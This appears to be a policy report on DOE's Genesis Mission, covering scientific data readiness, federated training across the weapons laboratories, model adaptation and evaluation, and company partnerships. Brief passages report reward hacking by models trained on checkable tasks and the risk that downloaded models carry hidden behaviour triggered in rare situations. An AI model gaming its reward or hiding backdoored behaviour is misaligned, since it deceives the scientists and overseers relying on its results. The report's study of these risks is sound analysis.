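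Brewer and colleagues at Oak Ridge sort datasets into five levels: raw, cleaned, labelled, feature-engineered (with the useful quantities already calculated) and fully AI-ready. Data at the top level is also split into files that thousands of chips can read at once.

At DIII-D, a fusion experiment in San Diego, researchers first extract the readings from each plasma "shot". They then cut the sensor streams into equal time windows, calculate quantities such as how fast a current is changing, and save the result in a standard format. Brewer and colleagues cite a 2019 DOE workshop where fusion researchers reported spending more than 70 per cent of their time preparing data.

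The most detailed public check of a DOE dataset comes from Jefferson Lab in Virginia. *Toward FAIR and AI-Ready Data* (Panta, Sawatzky and colleagues, 2026) assessed the data from GlueX, a nuclear physics experiment there, against the FAIR principles, a widely used 15-part standard for making data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. GlueX partially met five parts and did not meet the other ten.

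GlueX has good databases of beam energies, calibrations and other conditions, but they don't identify the data files they describe. The files have no permanent identifiers and there is no catalogue to search, so a physicist has to know how the collaboration names its folders to find data. An outsider could copy the whole archive and still be unable to reconstruct a particle's track. GlueX is only one experiment, and its own laboratory assessed it, but it is fairly modern, and data from older experiments may well be in a worse state.

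Meeting the FAIR standard would not be enough either, because a well-catalogued dataset can still be full of gaps. Panta and colleagues propose 26 further criteria, including completeness, duplication and measurement uncertainty. They think recording the uncertainties would be the most valuable improvement. At GlueX, much of the information about how precisely each part of the detector measures is in experts' heads or in the prose of papers. Without that information, a model can't distinguish precise readings from imprecise ones.

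The three off-the-shelf software packages examined give solid coverage of only 10 of the 26 criteria between them. One package fails any dataset whose rarest category has less than a tenth as many examples as its largest. That is a sensible warning for a company sorting customers, but physicists often build experiments to look for something rare, so a good physics dataset can fail the test.

**Permissions** can rule out data that is ready in every other way. The Genesis template for a "data card", a structured description of a dataset, requires entries on export controls, privacy and whether others may train on the data (McSpadden (2026), in *ModCon Metadata and Datacards*). Health records need anonymising first, and researchers on an experiment may want to publish before anyone else uses their results.

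McSpadden also argues that there is no universal standard for AI-ready data, "only AI-ready for X". A set of labelled images might work well for training a program to spot faulty magnets but be useless for a language model. DOE therefore can't prepare all its data once for every use, and has to decide which models it wants before it starts.

### Who finds and prepares the data?

The Genesis Mission's data team works across DOE and its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA. According to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Data Team*, the team sets common rules on access, licences and records of where data came from. The Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), which Stevens directs, does much of the practical work.

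ModCon (2026) lists nearly 30 people from 13 laboratories in its data standards group, with at least one assigned to each scientific model team. By April the group had linked eight catalogues, containing petabytes of data, to a central Genesis catalogue. Berkeley Lab's contributors, whom the lab calls "data detectives", track down datasets in biology, materials and applied energy and work out what is in them.

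ModCon's working definition of AI-ready data is much looser than Panta's. Data qualifies if it comes with some description and a program can load it into a model with a simple command. This is a practical way to start, but a dataset could qualify without the calibrations or uncertainties a physicist would want.

AI may do much of the cleaning. Berkeley Lab leads work on a toolkit that lets a scientist direct an agent such as Claude or Codex to convert files and draft data cards. If it works well, DOE could prepare old archives that it could never afford to clean by hand. But an agent can't recover a calibration that nobody wrote down, so the laboratories also need to interview the people who remember it. Jefferson Lab has a prototype that avoids the problem for new data by registering each file in a catalogue as the detector writes it.

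### Can rare data make up for less computing?

AlphaFold is the standard example used to argue that scientific data is valuable for AI. Google's DeepMind built it to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. In a blind contest in 2020, its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory measurements for roughly two-thirds of the proteins. Training took less than 10^22 operations, under a ten-thousandth of the benchmark for frontier-scale training.

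AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 known protein structures in the Protein Data Bank, which scientists had been filling since 1971. Each entry pairs a sequence with its measured shape in a standard format, so the archive is a large set of questions with correct answers. DeepMind still had to prepare the data extensively. Brewer and colleagues note that the system compares each protein with related sequences and extracts structural features before training starts.

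The Protein Data Bank began at Brookhaven, now a DOE laboratory, and scientists later used DOE's X-ray sources to determine many of its structures. But the data was open to everyone, so a company, Google DeepMind, could use it to build AlphaFold. Openness also helped make the data good, since thousands of outside scientists contributed to it, used it and found its mistakes. DOE would find it hard to get the same quality from an archive it kept to itself.

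Weather forecasting is a similar success. The National Academies say that decades of carefully reconstructed weather records allowed AI models to make forecasts in real time on a single chip, with far less computing than the usual simulations need.

Specialised language models have a weaker record. In 2023 Bloomberg trained a 50-billion-parameter model, BloombergGPT, on text that was about half financial. Within months other researchers found that GPT-4, a general model, beat it on most of the financial tests they compared, but not at identifying the names of people and companies. Bloomberg's data did not make up for the difference in computing, which outside estimates put at about a hundred times more for GPT-4.

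These cases differ in what the general models could already do. GPT-4 had learned from ordinary text to read and reason, and those skills carried over to finance, but no amount of such text would have taught it to predict how proteins fold. The Shanghai laboratory's lead over Google's model lasted longest in materials and satellite images, which fits this pattern fairly well.

Rare data can replace a lot of computing when it contains information missing from general models' training data and the task has known answers to learn from. The Energy Department's fusion recordings and X-ray measurements may meet both conditions, but its published papers mostly don't, because AI companies have them too.

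The weapons laboratories' text is a special case because it is irreplaceable. Extra computing can't teach a model a test result that has never left Livermore. But the only set whose size is public, Sandia's, is small, at 150 million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on it once would take 6.3 × 10^19 operations, or about 13 seconds on Frontier at 35 per cent utilisation. That is too little text to teach a model to write a sentence, so the laboratories would have to start from an existing model.

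### Training a shared model without moving the data

The three weapons laboratories can't easily share their restricted data, even with one another. Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* describes a prototype called Chandler that works around this with a method called federated learning. Each laboratory trains its own copy of a model on its own data and sends out only the changed weights. Software averages the three sets of weights and returns the result to each laboratory for another round of training. The laboratories had to sign an agreement before they could exchange weights.

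Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues published the lessons of this work in *From Pilots to Production* (September 2026). The team continued pre-training Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. For the published tests, it used public arXiv papers that appeared after Meta stopped collecting data for Llama 3, split evenly among the laboratories. Using public papers let the team compare federated training with ordinary training on all the papers at once, which it could not do with restricted data.

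Carlson's slides give the training times for two passes through the papers:

| Model | All the papers at one site | Sandia's third only | Federated across three sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 20 hours | 7 hours | 11 hours |
| 8 billion parameters | 45 hours | 15 hours | 28 hours |
| 70 billion parameters | 38 hours | 12 hours | unfinished |

(The 70-billion-parameter model took less time than the middle one because it ran on 64 chips instead of four.) If exchanging weights took no time, the federated runs should have taken about as long as Sandia's third alone. They took 4 and 13 hours longer, partly because jobs sometimes had to queue. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the overhead nearly doubled the time.

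Kotevska and colleagues also report that training speed grew almost in proportion to the number of nodes, up to 32, on both NVIDIA and AMD chips. The tests ran within a single laboratory's machine, so they don't show how well training scales across sites. Thirty-two nodes is only about 0.3 per cent of El Capitan's nodes, which use the same AMD chips. The result is still useful to DOE because the same software ran well on two makers' hardware.

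The team compared three programs for coordinating the exchange: NVIDIA's FLARE, Flower Labs' Flower, and Argonne's APPFL. All three had trouble with the size of the weights at first. Their developers responded quickly, but Carlson still found Flower and APPFL somewhat slow at communicating, and the team used FLARE for most of the work.

Memory was the first obstacle. The coordinating software needs several copies of the model for averaging, but it runs on login nodes, the small shared computers through which people reach a supercomputer. Each copy of the largest Llama takes about 130 gigabytes. (The team gives this as the size with 32-bit weights, but it matches 16-bit weights; 32-bit weights would take about 280 gigabytes.) The developers largely solved the problem by compressing the weights and streaming them from files.

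**Reliability and waiting times** are harder to fix. The coordinating programs need to save their progress better, so that a failure at one site doesn't force every site to start again. The sites also have to stay in constant contact, even though the coordinating software is idle for most of a run. In a separate small test on DOE's unclassified computers, waiting for jobs to start could take longer than the training. Argonne researchers have since developed a method that accounts for these queues, and in simulations it reached the target accuracy 60 per cent faster than existing methods.

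Neither Carlson nor Kotevska and colleagues report how good the three laboratories' models were, so it is unclear how much quality they lose by averaging weights instead of pooling data. A second project fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on chemistry tasks across Frontier, Aurora and two smaller DOE machines. Each site had a different type of task, and the shared model made smaller errors on the test questions than any site's own model. This is good evidence that the sites gained from one another's data, but the data was public and the model was small.

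The three weapons laboratories have since run the system on classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained on their own restricted data. Keeping the raw files in place isn't enough to make this safe, because an attacker can sometimes work out parts of the training data from a model's weights. Adding random noise during training reduces the risk but can make the model worse, and Kotevska and colleagues say nobody has properly measured the leakage from models of this size. Until someone does, the laboratories should protect the finished weights as strictly as the most secret document used in training, which would leave few people able to use the model.

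## Could the laboratories adapt and evaluate existing models instead?

The laboratories already adapt existing models, which takes little computing. Oak Ridge and Argonne staff helped train one of Meta's open models further on astronomy papers, using about 3 per cent of Frontier for a few days. The resulting model scored as well on a test of astronomical knowledge as commercial models released months later. But adaptation sometimes makes a model worse, and it depends on others releasing good models. The laboratories can also do parts of model evaluation that companies can't.

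The methods of adaptation differ in how much access a laboratory needs as well as in cost:

| Method | What it changes | Access needed | Computing needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and documents | nothing inside the model | a connection to any model | only enough to run the model |
| Fine-tuning | the weights, slightly | the weights, or a company's tuning service | hours or days on tens to hundreds of chips |
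| Continued pre-training | the weights, more deeply | the weights, preferably from before post-training | about 4 × 10^22 operations in the example below |
| Reinforcement learning | the weights | the weights and a reliable automatic check | many attempts at each task, plus checking them |
| Distillation | a second, smaller model | a large model's output and permission to train on it | running the large model, then training the small one |
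| Small scientific model | a new model | no outside model, but suitable data | often 10^22 operations or less |

### Tools and documents

A general model is not trained on a laboratory's internal records, but the laboratory can supply relevant passages from them through retrieval. Software splits the records into passages, indexes them, and adds the best matches to each question before the model answers. Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so the laboratory can switch to a better model whenever one becomes available.

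Argonne uses retrieval at the Advanced Photon Source, its large X-ray facility. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches about 29 million tokens of logbooks, manuals, repair requests and operators' chat messages. A large model would learn little from training on so little text, but a technician with a broken magnet may need only one old logbook entry. On 50 test questions, the full system's answers contained 70 per cent of the essential facts, compared with 64 per cent when it used a simple keyword search. With so few questions, that difference could be chance. Removing the component that re-ranks the passages lowered the score by about 33 points, a much clearer difference. Staff asked the system about eight questions a day, so few of them can have relied on it much.

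The same approach works in bulk with downloaded models. ModCon, the consortium Stevens directs, ran 1.4 billion tokens through Meta's Llama 3.3 70B in 35 minutes on about a fifth of Aurora. At that rate, the model could process all of DOE's reports and papers, which total 23 billion tokens by the lower estimate, in about ten hours.

A model can also operate tools, such as analysis programs or an instrument's controls. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Multistage Physics Experiments* (2025), Hellert, Bertwistle and colleagues gave a language model access to the controls of Berkeley Lab's Advanced Light Source, which have more than 230,000 channels. A user asked in plain English for an experiment that moved a set of magnets through their range while measuring the beam. The system planned the experiment, found the right channels, wrote the scripts and ran them, with an operator approving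 any change to the machine. The team estimates that preparation took a few minutes instead of several hours. The measurement still took an hour, so the whole job became perhaps five times faster.

The assistant can use a model on one local machine or a commercial one such as Claude or Gemini. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) reports that Osprey, the software behind it, now runs at several accelerators. Its developers expect to replace the models but keep the connections to the instruments. This seems sensible, because companies will keep improving the models but are unlikely to learn the quirks of each accelerator.

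### Fine-tuning

Unlike retrieval, fine-tuning can give a model a skill it lacks, such as recognising plant cells in an X-ray scan, by training it on a fairly small set of examples. SYNAPS-I, a project of five laboratories led by Berkeley Lab, fine-tuned two of Meta's open image models on scans from DOE's X-ray sources. One model traces the outlines of objects and the other helps identify them.

The project's first demonstration used scans of grapevine stems during a drought. Experts had needed a month to label the water vessels in each scan. The fine-tuned models, running on 300 NVIDIA A100 chips, produce a labelled three-dimensional image in about 15 minutes. These figures come from Meta (2026), which has an interest in the project's success and doesn't report how closely the labels match the experts'. But a scientist who gets an image while the sample is in the beam can still change the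 experiment.

The laboratories keep unpublished data on government computers, so the team needed models it could download. Starting from Meta's models also meant the team didn't have to train a new one to recognize edges and surfaces.

### Continued pre-training

Continued pre-training on scientific text changes a model more deeply than fine-tuning, but it still costs little. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^11 = 4.2 × 10^22 operations, or about 1/2,400 of the frontier yardstick. At 35 per cent utilisation, the whole Frontier supercomputer would take about 2.3 hours, compared with 230 days for the yardstick. Renting the compute would cost $40,000 to $67,000, under the same assumptions that give $95 million to $160 million for a frontier-scale run. A laboratory could try 20 different mixtures of text for about $800,000 to $1.3 million,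 roughly what Anthropic spends on one employee in a year.

de Haan, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *AstroMLab 4*, did something very similar. They took Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and continued its pre-training on about 250,000 papers, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and some textbooks. The run occupied 2,048 of Frontier's processors for about three and a half days, or a week if the team counted each pair of processors as one chip. Fine-tuning took about a quarter as long again.

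The result, AstroSage, scored 89.0 per cent on a cleaned-up version of the astronomy test that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had once led. The team had kept the articles behind the questions out of the training data. The Llama model that AstroSage started from scored 82.5, and Llama 3.1 405B, nearly six times AstroSage's size, scored 85.8. AstroSage's higher score is a counterexample to Lockwood's claim that a specialised model loses to a larger general one. AstroSage also beat every general model the team tested that was available when the team finished in May 2025.

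The lead lasted about six months. By the end of 2025, Claude 4.5 Opus had matched AstroSage's score, GPT-5.2 was 0.4 points ahead and Gemini 3 Flash was 1.3 points ahead. AstroSage was still much cheaper to run. The team estimated that processing the whole archive of astronomy papers would cost $1,000 with AstroSage and $10,000 with Gemini 3 Flash. Professional astronomers score about 67 per cent on the questions, but because these mostly test memory, AstroSage's higher score doesn't show that it is a better astronomer.

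An earlier attempt by some of the same people went badly. In *AstroMLab 2*, Pan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) found that continued pre-training on astronomy papers lowered a 7-billion-parameter Llama model's score from 50 to 41 per cent. Such losses are called catastrophic forgetting, because training on new text can overwrite weights that older skills depend on. The same kind of training raised a 70-billion-parameter version's score by two points, but the chatbot the team made from it scored six points below Meta's. The team blamed its 30,000 fine-tuning conversations, only about a third of which concerned astronomy.

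For AstroSage, de Haan's team mixed general web text into each pass through the papers, a technique called replay. They also used far more fine-tuning data and blended the finished weights with those of Meta's own chat model. These precautions are now public, so another laboratory could copy them.

A test on newer models suggests that the gains extend beyond recalling facts. *FrontierMat* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents 330 problems in which a model must predict or interpret the results of real materials research, some of it unpublished. The team, based mainly in Singapore and China, then adapted Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an Alibaba model with only 3 billion active parameters. Its score rose from 36.7 to 55.4 per cent, level with GPT-6-Astra's 53.7, and its average performance on general tests did not fall. The gain may be somewhat overstated, because the team designed both the test and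 the training recipe, and chose training text that helped with a type of problem that makes up two-fifths of the test. But the model also improved on other groups' materials tests.

### Reinforcement learning on scientific tasks

Continued pre-training needs text, but reinforcement learning needs tasks whose answers a program can check, and physics has many of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics*, Cai, Utkarsh and colleagues (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to write programs that solve the equations of fluid flow, heat and similar processes. The team, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used NERSC, DOE's computing centre at Berkeley.

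A pass-or-fail check isn't ideal here, because two programs can both run and one can be a hundred times as accurate. The team therefore used a graded reward:

reward = V × exp(−E/T₁) × exp(−P/T₂)

V is 1 if the program runs and returns usable numbers, and 0 otherwise. E is the program's error compared with a trusted solution. P measures how differently the two solutions satisfy the original equation, and the constants T₁ and T₂ set how strict the scoring is. If T₁ were 0.1, for example, a program with a 1 per cent error would keep 90 per cent of the reward, and one with a 10 per cent error would keep 37 per cent. The model writes several programs for each problem, and training makes the ones that score above average for that group more likely.

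The graded reward beat a pass-or-fail one by 8 to 13 percentage points and reduced the error by 38 per cent. On the types of equation used in training, the small models could outperform a much larger frontier model. However, the team asked each model to write its program in a single attempt, whereas people normally let a frontier model run its code and fix the mistakes.

This is some support for the idea that the laboratories' simulation computers could help with reinforcement learning. *Improving HPC Code Generation Capability of LLMs via Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes another use for supercomputers, which is to run each program a model writes and reward the model for the program's speed. The amount of computing needed depends heavily on the check. A heat equation takes moments to solve, but if every attempt required a full reactor simulation, checking could take far more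 computing than training.

A model will also exploit any flaw in the check, which is known as reward hacking. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, calls this a common failure and finds that checking an agent's work is often a bigger obstacle than the limits of the agent's ability. Reported gains can also be overstated. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) repeated several comparisons with equal computing budgets and screened for test questions the models might have memorised, and some widely cited gains shrank a lot or disappeared.

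### Distillation

Distillation, which Lockwood recommended to DOE, needs only a large model's output, not its weights. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested how much a 3-billion-parameter Llama model learns this way. The model solved 3 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems after training only on questions and final answers, and 52 to 55 per cent after training on reasoning written by GPT, Claude or Gemini models. On harder competition problems, training on this reasoning improved the score by at most five percentage points over training on final answers alone.

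The first result is less impressive than it looks, because Meta's own tuned version of the same small model solves more than 70 per cent of the school problems. The result does show that the reasoning helps much more than the answers do. Companies often hide their models' full reasoning and show a summary instead. The study found that summaries still help, but less than the full reasoning.

The astronomy models are the closest laboratory example. *AstroMLab 3* (2024) describes an 8-billion-parameter predecessor of AstroSage, trained partly on millions of question-and-answer pairs written by other models. The model scored 80.9 per cent on the astronomy test, about the same as GPT-4o at the time. On the cleaned-up questions used a year later, it scored 81.9 per cent and GPT-4o scored 85.1, so the two may never have been quite equal. But the model is small enough to run on one ordinary AI chip.

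AI companies' standard terms usually forbid customers from using a model's output to build a competing model. So DOE would need a clear agreement with the company before distilling a commercial model into one it planned to publish.

### Small scientific models

For data that isn't language, the laboratories may do better to train a small model from scratch. Argonne's weather model AERIS shows how good such models can be. Training a 2-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of measurements takes 1.2 × 10^22 operations, or about 40 minutes on all of Frontier. Producing the data can take much more computing, especially if it comes from simulations.

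DOE organises much of this work through ModCon. The consortium's presentation *Building Transformational AI & Data for Science* (2026) lists 16 early model teams, seven of them led by Argonne. The teams cover fields including fusion, imaging, the power grid, combustion and biology, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon*.

ModCon asked each team for up to five research needs. The most common request, from seven teams, was for help building surrogates, which are fast AI approximations of slow simulations. Training a large language model was not on the list, though only some of the teams had replied.

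ModCon promises "self-improving" models, meaning that its software compares a model's predictions with new experimental results and retrains the model when the two diverge. This is more modest than the term suggests, but it is useful for an accelerator whose behaviour changes from month to month. In April 2026 the software existed, but the team was still working on running it at large scale.

It is less clear how far one small model can serve many experiments. MIT's *Extending FM4NPP Across Silicon Trackers and Lepton Collider Data*, a proposal with Iowa State University and Brookhaven, would extend an existing particle-physics model to other detectors and another kind of collider. If such transfers fail, the laboratories will have to build and maintain a separate model for almost every instrument. ModCon's catalogue already has more than 330 entries for models and agents.

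A large language model can also plan a study and call a small model to predict how a plasma or a battery will behave. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team* describes this as the plan. Agents would be built on American companies' best reasoning models, and the laboratories would supply the specialised predictors. DOE would then need a good language model but would not have to train one itself.

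### What adaptation can't fix

Most adaptation leaves the **base model's weaknesses** in place. AstroSage handles only text because the Llama model it was built from does, and de Haan's team expects general models to be better than AstroSage at complex mathematics. The base model also becomes outdated, and the laboratory then has to repeat the extra training on a newer one because it can't simply be transferred. Repeating it every year would be affordable, at $40,000 to $67,000 in computing each time, provided the laboratory had kept its data and test questions in good order.

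**Licence terms** can conflict with DOE's work. AstroSage carries Meta's Llama licence, and Meta's standard policy for Llama 3.1 prohibits use in the nuclear industries. Meta made an exception for American national security agencies and their contractors in November 2024, but a reactor company that wanted to use a laboratory's adapted model might not qualify.

**Chinese models** are a harder problem, and they include many of the strongest open-weight models. A downloaded model doesn't send data to China by itself, but its developers could have trained it to behave differently in some rare situation, and nobody can reliably rule that out by inspecting the weights. If a model only proposes materials that scientists then test, hidden behaviour would mostly waste their time. It would be much more serious in a model that writes security software or controls an accelerator.

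The performance lost by avoiding Chinese models may be tolerable. In de Haan's comparison, the best Chinese open model, DeepSeek R1, scored 2.4 points higher than the best American one, Llama 3.1 405B. Adapting a smaller Llama added 6.5 points, which more than closed the gap. But astronomy may be an easy case, and Meta's Llama 3.1 is now more than two years old. Argonne National Laboratory says the Genesis models, starting with Genesis-Science-1, are meant to increase the supply of American open models.

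### Evaluating other people's models

A laboratory that adapts models needs to know which one is best for a task, and existing tests often don't show this. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3.5, which scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent on a set of questions from an Indian graduate entrance exam in materials science. Their own test, which instead used questions about the results of recent experiments, separated the two by nearly 19 points. Of the 330 problems in that test, 129 were not solved by any general model.

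The laboratories are unusually well placed to write such tests. Their X-ray sources and reactors produce new results every week, and until the scientists publish them, those results can't be in any model's training data. A laboratory could ask several models to predict the outcome of an experiment before running it. It could also draw on many specialists. *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models* (Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues, 2025), an assessment of commercial models for nuclear energy research, has 50 authors, all at Oak Ridge.

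ModCon is building a shared system for this called the Genesis Mission Proving Ground. A team registers a model and a test, and the software runs the test, records the results and looks for unusual errors. Specialists can review the output, and a leaderboard like the public ones ranks the models. Stefan Wild of Berkeley Lab leads the work, and the lab says the system will track accuracy, robustness and several kinds of scientific validity. The first language-model tests include SciCode, which covers scientific programming, and CritPt, which covers physics research problems. The model teams supply other tests, including one on dividing scientific images into parts.

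DOE will have to protect the Proving Ground's independence. ModCon both builds and evaluates models, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google belong to the Genesis consortium. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, is helping to build the tests. These ties don't make the results wrong, but DOE could reassure outsiders by keeping some test questions secret from all model developers, including its own teams.

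Nuclear risks are the clearest case for government testing. A company can't easily find out whether its model would help someone build a nuclear weapon, because most of its staff may not know what information is dangerous, and those who do may not be allowed to discuss it. The weapons laboratories have cleared experts and secure computers. The Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence Testbeds at DOE* reports that laboratory teams work with other agencies to test AI models for risks involving weapons of mass destruction and cyber attacks. Anthropic has worked with DOE's nuclear security agency on such tests since 2024, and they later developed a filter meant to distinguish dangerous nuclear questions from ordinary ones. The laboratories can give a company a general verdict or a filter without revealing the secrets behind it.

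### Do evaluators need to have trained large models?

For much of this work, subject knowledge matters more than experience in training models. *K2-Horizon* describes a materials problem that a model failed in all four attempts because it converted a unit by dividing by 1,000 instead of multiplying. A physicist who had never trained a model could spot that error.

But *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by developers of open-source models, also describes a marking error that subject experts could miss. When every attempt at a problem fails, the problem may be hard, or the program that marks it may be wrong. The developers found that false failures most often came from a mistake shared by the reference answer and the marking program, so the two agreed with each other and every correct answer was rejected. They now trust a hard problem only after an independent check substitutes the expected answer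 into the original question. People who build reinforcement learning tasks learn this quickly because a faulty task spoils their training, but evaluators can also learn it from them.

Experience of adapting models is harder to do without. An evaluator who could only prompt Qwen3.5 would have scored it at 37 per cent on materials research, but further training could raise that to 55 per cent. This gap matters most for dangerous abilities in open-weight models, because anyone who downloads the weights can train them too. An evaluator should therefore try fine-tuning an open-weight model before calling it safe. For a model of this size, a laboratory could do that with a tiny share of its computers.

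Evaluators who want to forecast how the next generation of models will perform also need some pre-training experience, because they have to train models of several sizes and see how performance changes. These runs can be small, as Marin's forecasting runs were. Two ModCon scientists are already preparing guidance on this method for the model teams.

Having experience with a frontier-scale training run would still help the laboratories judge what companies report about their own runs, but they could get that experience by hiring or borrowing a handful of people from companies. Britain's AI Security Institute has never trained a frontier model, yet it tests the leading companies' newest models and has recruited some of its staff from those companies.

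## What do the laboratories gain and give up by working with companies?

The laboratories get much stronger models from companies than they could train themselves, often for little money at first. But they then depend on suppliers that can change the price, the terms or the model, and they get less practice at training models. The biggest threats to their access in 2026 came from the US government, which banned one company's products across its agencies and later forced the same company to switch off its two newest models for more than two weeks.

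### Three ways to use a company's model

The simplest arrangement is for a laboratory to send questions to a closed model running on the company's computers. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore extended Claude for Enterprise, a subscription service for organisations, to its staff of about 10,000, according to Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise* (2025). Livermore needs no chips for this and can move to a new Claude model as soon as Anthropic offers one. But it can't keep a copy of the model or run it on a computer with no outside connection.

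A laboratory can also run a company's model weights on its own supercomputer, as Los Alamos does on Venado. OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install one of its reasoning models there for scientists from Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*). Los Alamos moved Venado to a classified network in 2025, and by 28 August it was running OpenAI's o3, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so the weapons scientists started one generation behind the public, though with a far better model than any laboratory had trained. It isn't publicly clear whether they may fine-tune o3 or how often OpenAI has to supply a newer model.

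Reflection AI, an American start-up, offers more freedom. Under an agreement that Axios reported in May 2026 in *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission*, it will supply models that DOE can customise with its own data, and will use DOE's computers as the models spread through Genesis projects. Misha Laskin, its chief executive, told Axios that "You can't do scientific discovery on a closed model". He has a commercial interest in that claim, and Livermore's scientists seem to find closed models useful. The deal's weaker point is that DOE picked Reflection as a supplier for all 17 laboratories before outsiders could test its main product, a frontier open-weight model that it planned to release later in the year.

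The third arrangement is to build a model together, as DOE and Arcee are doing with Genesis-Science-1.

| Example | Where the model runs | Can the laboratory change it? | What DOE provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at Livermore | on the company's service | only as far as the company allows | a subscription fee |
| OpenAI's o3 on Venado | on a classified laboratory machine | not publicly known | the computer |
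| Reflection AI's models | on DOE machines | yes | computing and its own data |
| Genesis-Science-1 | anywhere, after release | yes | problems, data, working environments and judgement |

### Who does what on Genesis-Science-1

Arcee AI's *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) describes a "trillion-parameter-class" language model and software that lets it carry out long research tasks. Arcee announced the project on 22 July 2026, about two weeks before DOE's launch notice. Arcee obtains the computing power, prepares the training data, does all the training and handles the release. DOE's scientists choose the problems, supply material from their work, design tests and judge the results.

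Stevens had wanted the laboratories to do most of this work themselves. DOE has kept the parts that need scientific knowledge and given companies the parts that need experience training large models, roughly as Lockwood recommended.

Much of the laboratories' contribution will be "workbenches", which reconstruct real research, including its mess. A scientist might inherit an old Fortran program, a simulation that stopped halfway and several conflicting run logs. The model has to work out which result to trust and whether to repair the program or start again. According to Arcee AI's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the first workbenches will cover modernising supercomputer code, analysing experiments, running simulations, materials science and energy systems.

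Training a model to repair code is a good use of the laboratories' run logs, which companies can't easily get. Many of these repair tasks also suit reinforcement learning, because a program can check whether the repaired code runs and gives the right answer. But DOE has to review all material before release, so the model won't learn from classified work. A weapons laboratory would have to train it on that work later, on the laboratory's own machines.

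The model's tools will run in isolated environments, and the software will record each prompt, code change and dataset so that another researcher can retrace the work. People will approve decisions that involve safety, security, publication or the use of computing time. The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* warns that such controls are still needed when the weights are open, and that each institution has to design and enforce its own. A university that downloads the weights could run them without any controls.

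Arcee hasn't published the number of active parameters or training tokens. If it keeps the proportions of its largest existing model, a trillion-parameter version would have about 33 billion active parameters. Training that on 17 trillion tokens would take about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or a thirtieth of the frontier yardstick. In theory, the whole Frontier supercomputer could do it in about eight days at 35 per cent utilisation. DOE could therefore have supplied the chips, but it had much less to offer in tested training software and experienced people.

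The schedule suggests that DOE's data will shape the later stages of training more than the earlier ones. Arcee is building Genesis-Science-1 on its next generation of Trinity models and promised to release it before the end of 2026. Contributors of scientific text and code had until 28 August to deliver, which left about four months for the remaining work. DOE also invited contributors to "future pretraining cycles" and expects new application deadlines every three months. The project may therefore resemble the Shanghai laboratory's work with Alibaba's model, but with an American base model.

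### What will be open, and on whose terms?

Arcee and DOE have promised to publish the weights, a technical report, and some of the workbenches and demonstrations, but they have not promised to publish the training data. Without it, scientists would be unable to check what the model learned from, which was one of Stevens's original complaints about commercial models. DOE does seem to want more openness in general. In its August notice, it asked other developers for base models with "transparent provenance", meaning a clear record of where the models came from.

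The terms for contributors make full publication less likely. Universities, companies and laboratories keep ownership of what they share, and each states how Arcee and DOE may handle it. Applicants first send only a description of their material. Before making a final choice, DOE checks the material's scientific fit, rights and technical suitability, and whether experts are available to help. Chosen contributors get credit in the technical report and early access to test the model. Arcee and DOE haven't announced any payment.

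Owning their data protects contributors less than it seems to. Once Arcee has trained on a dataset and published the weights, anyone can keep a copy of them, and the contributor can't take back what the model learned. A company with valuable measurements would probably hold back the best ones.

By early December 2026, Arcee and DOE had not announced a release, with less than four weeks left in the year they had promised it. A short delay would matter little, but it would be more worrying if the model came out without tests showing that it beats both the Trinity model it is built on and the closed models that laboratory scientists already use.

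### Can a company of 30 people do this?

Arcee is small but has already trained a large model, Trinity Large. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the model is a mixture of experts with 398 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active, and Arcee trained it on more than 17 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, the training took 1.3 × 10^24 operations, which is about 14 times as many as the largest run a national laboratory is known to have finished, but only a seventy-fifth of the frontier yardstick. NVIDIA reports that Arcee used 2,048 of its Blackwell Ultra chips, about half as many chips as the Swiss used for Apertus.

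Accounts of how Arcee AI spent $20 million differ slightly. VentureBeat's *Arcee's new open source Trinity Large Thinking* reports that the company, which had 30 staff and just under $50 million in total funding, committed the money to a single training run. According to a Fortune headline shown in Arcee AI's *Building Open Intelligence*, the same sum paid for four models. The headline is probably closer to the truth. At 35 per cent utilisation and $3 to $5 per chip-hour, the computation for Trinity Large would have cost only about $1.3 million to $2.1 million. Even at a third of that utilisation, it would have cost under $7 million, so the rest must have gone on other things, such as the smaller models and experiments.

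Twenty million dollars is very little by DOE's standards, about a sixteenth of what the department awarded for the Genesis platform. Arcee hasn't said who is paying for the computing behind Genesis-Science-1, which should take roughly two and a half times as many operations to train as Trinity Large.

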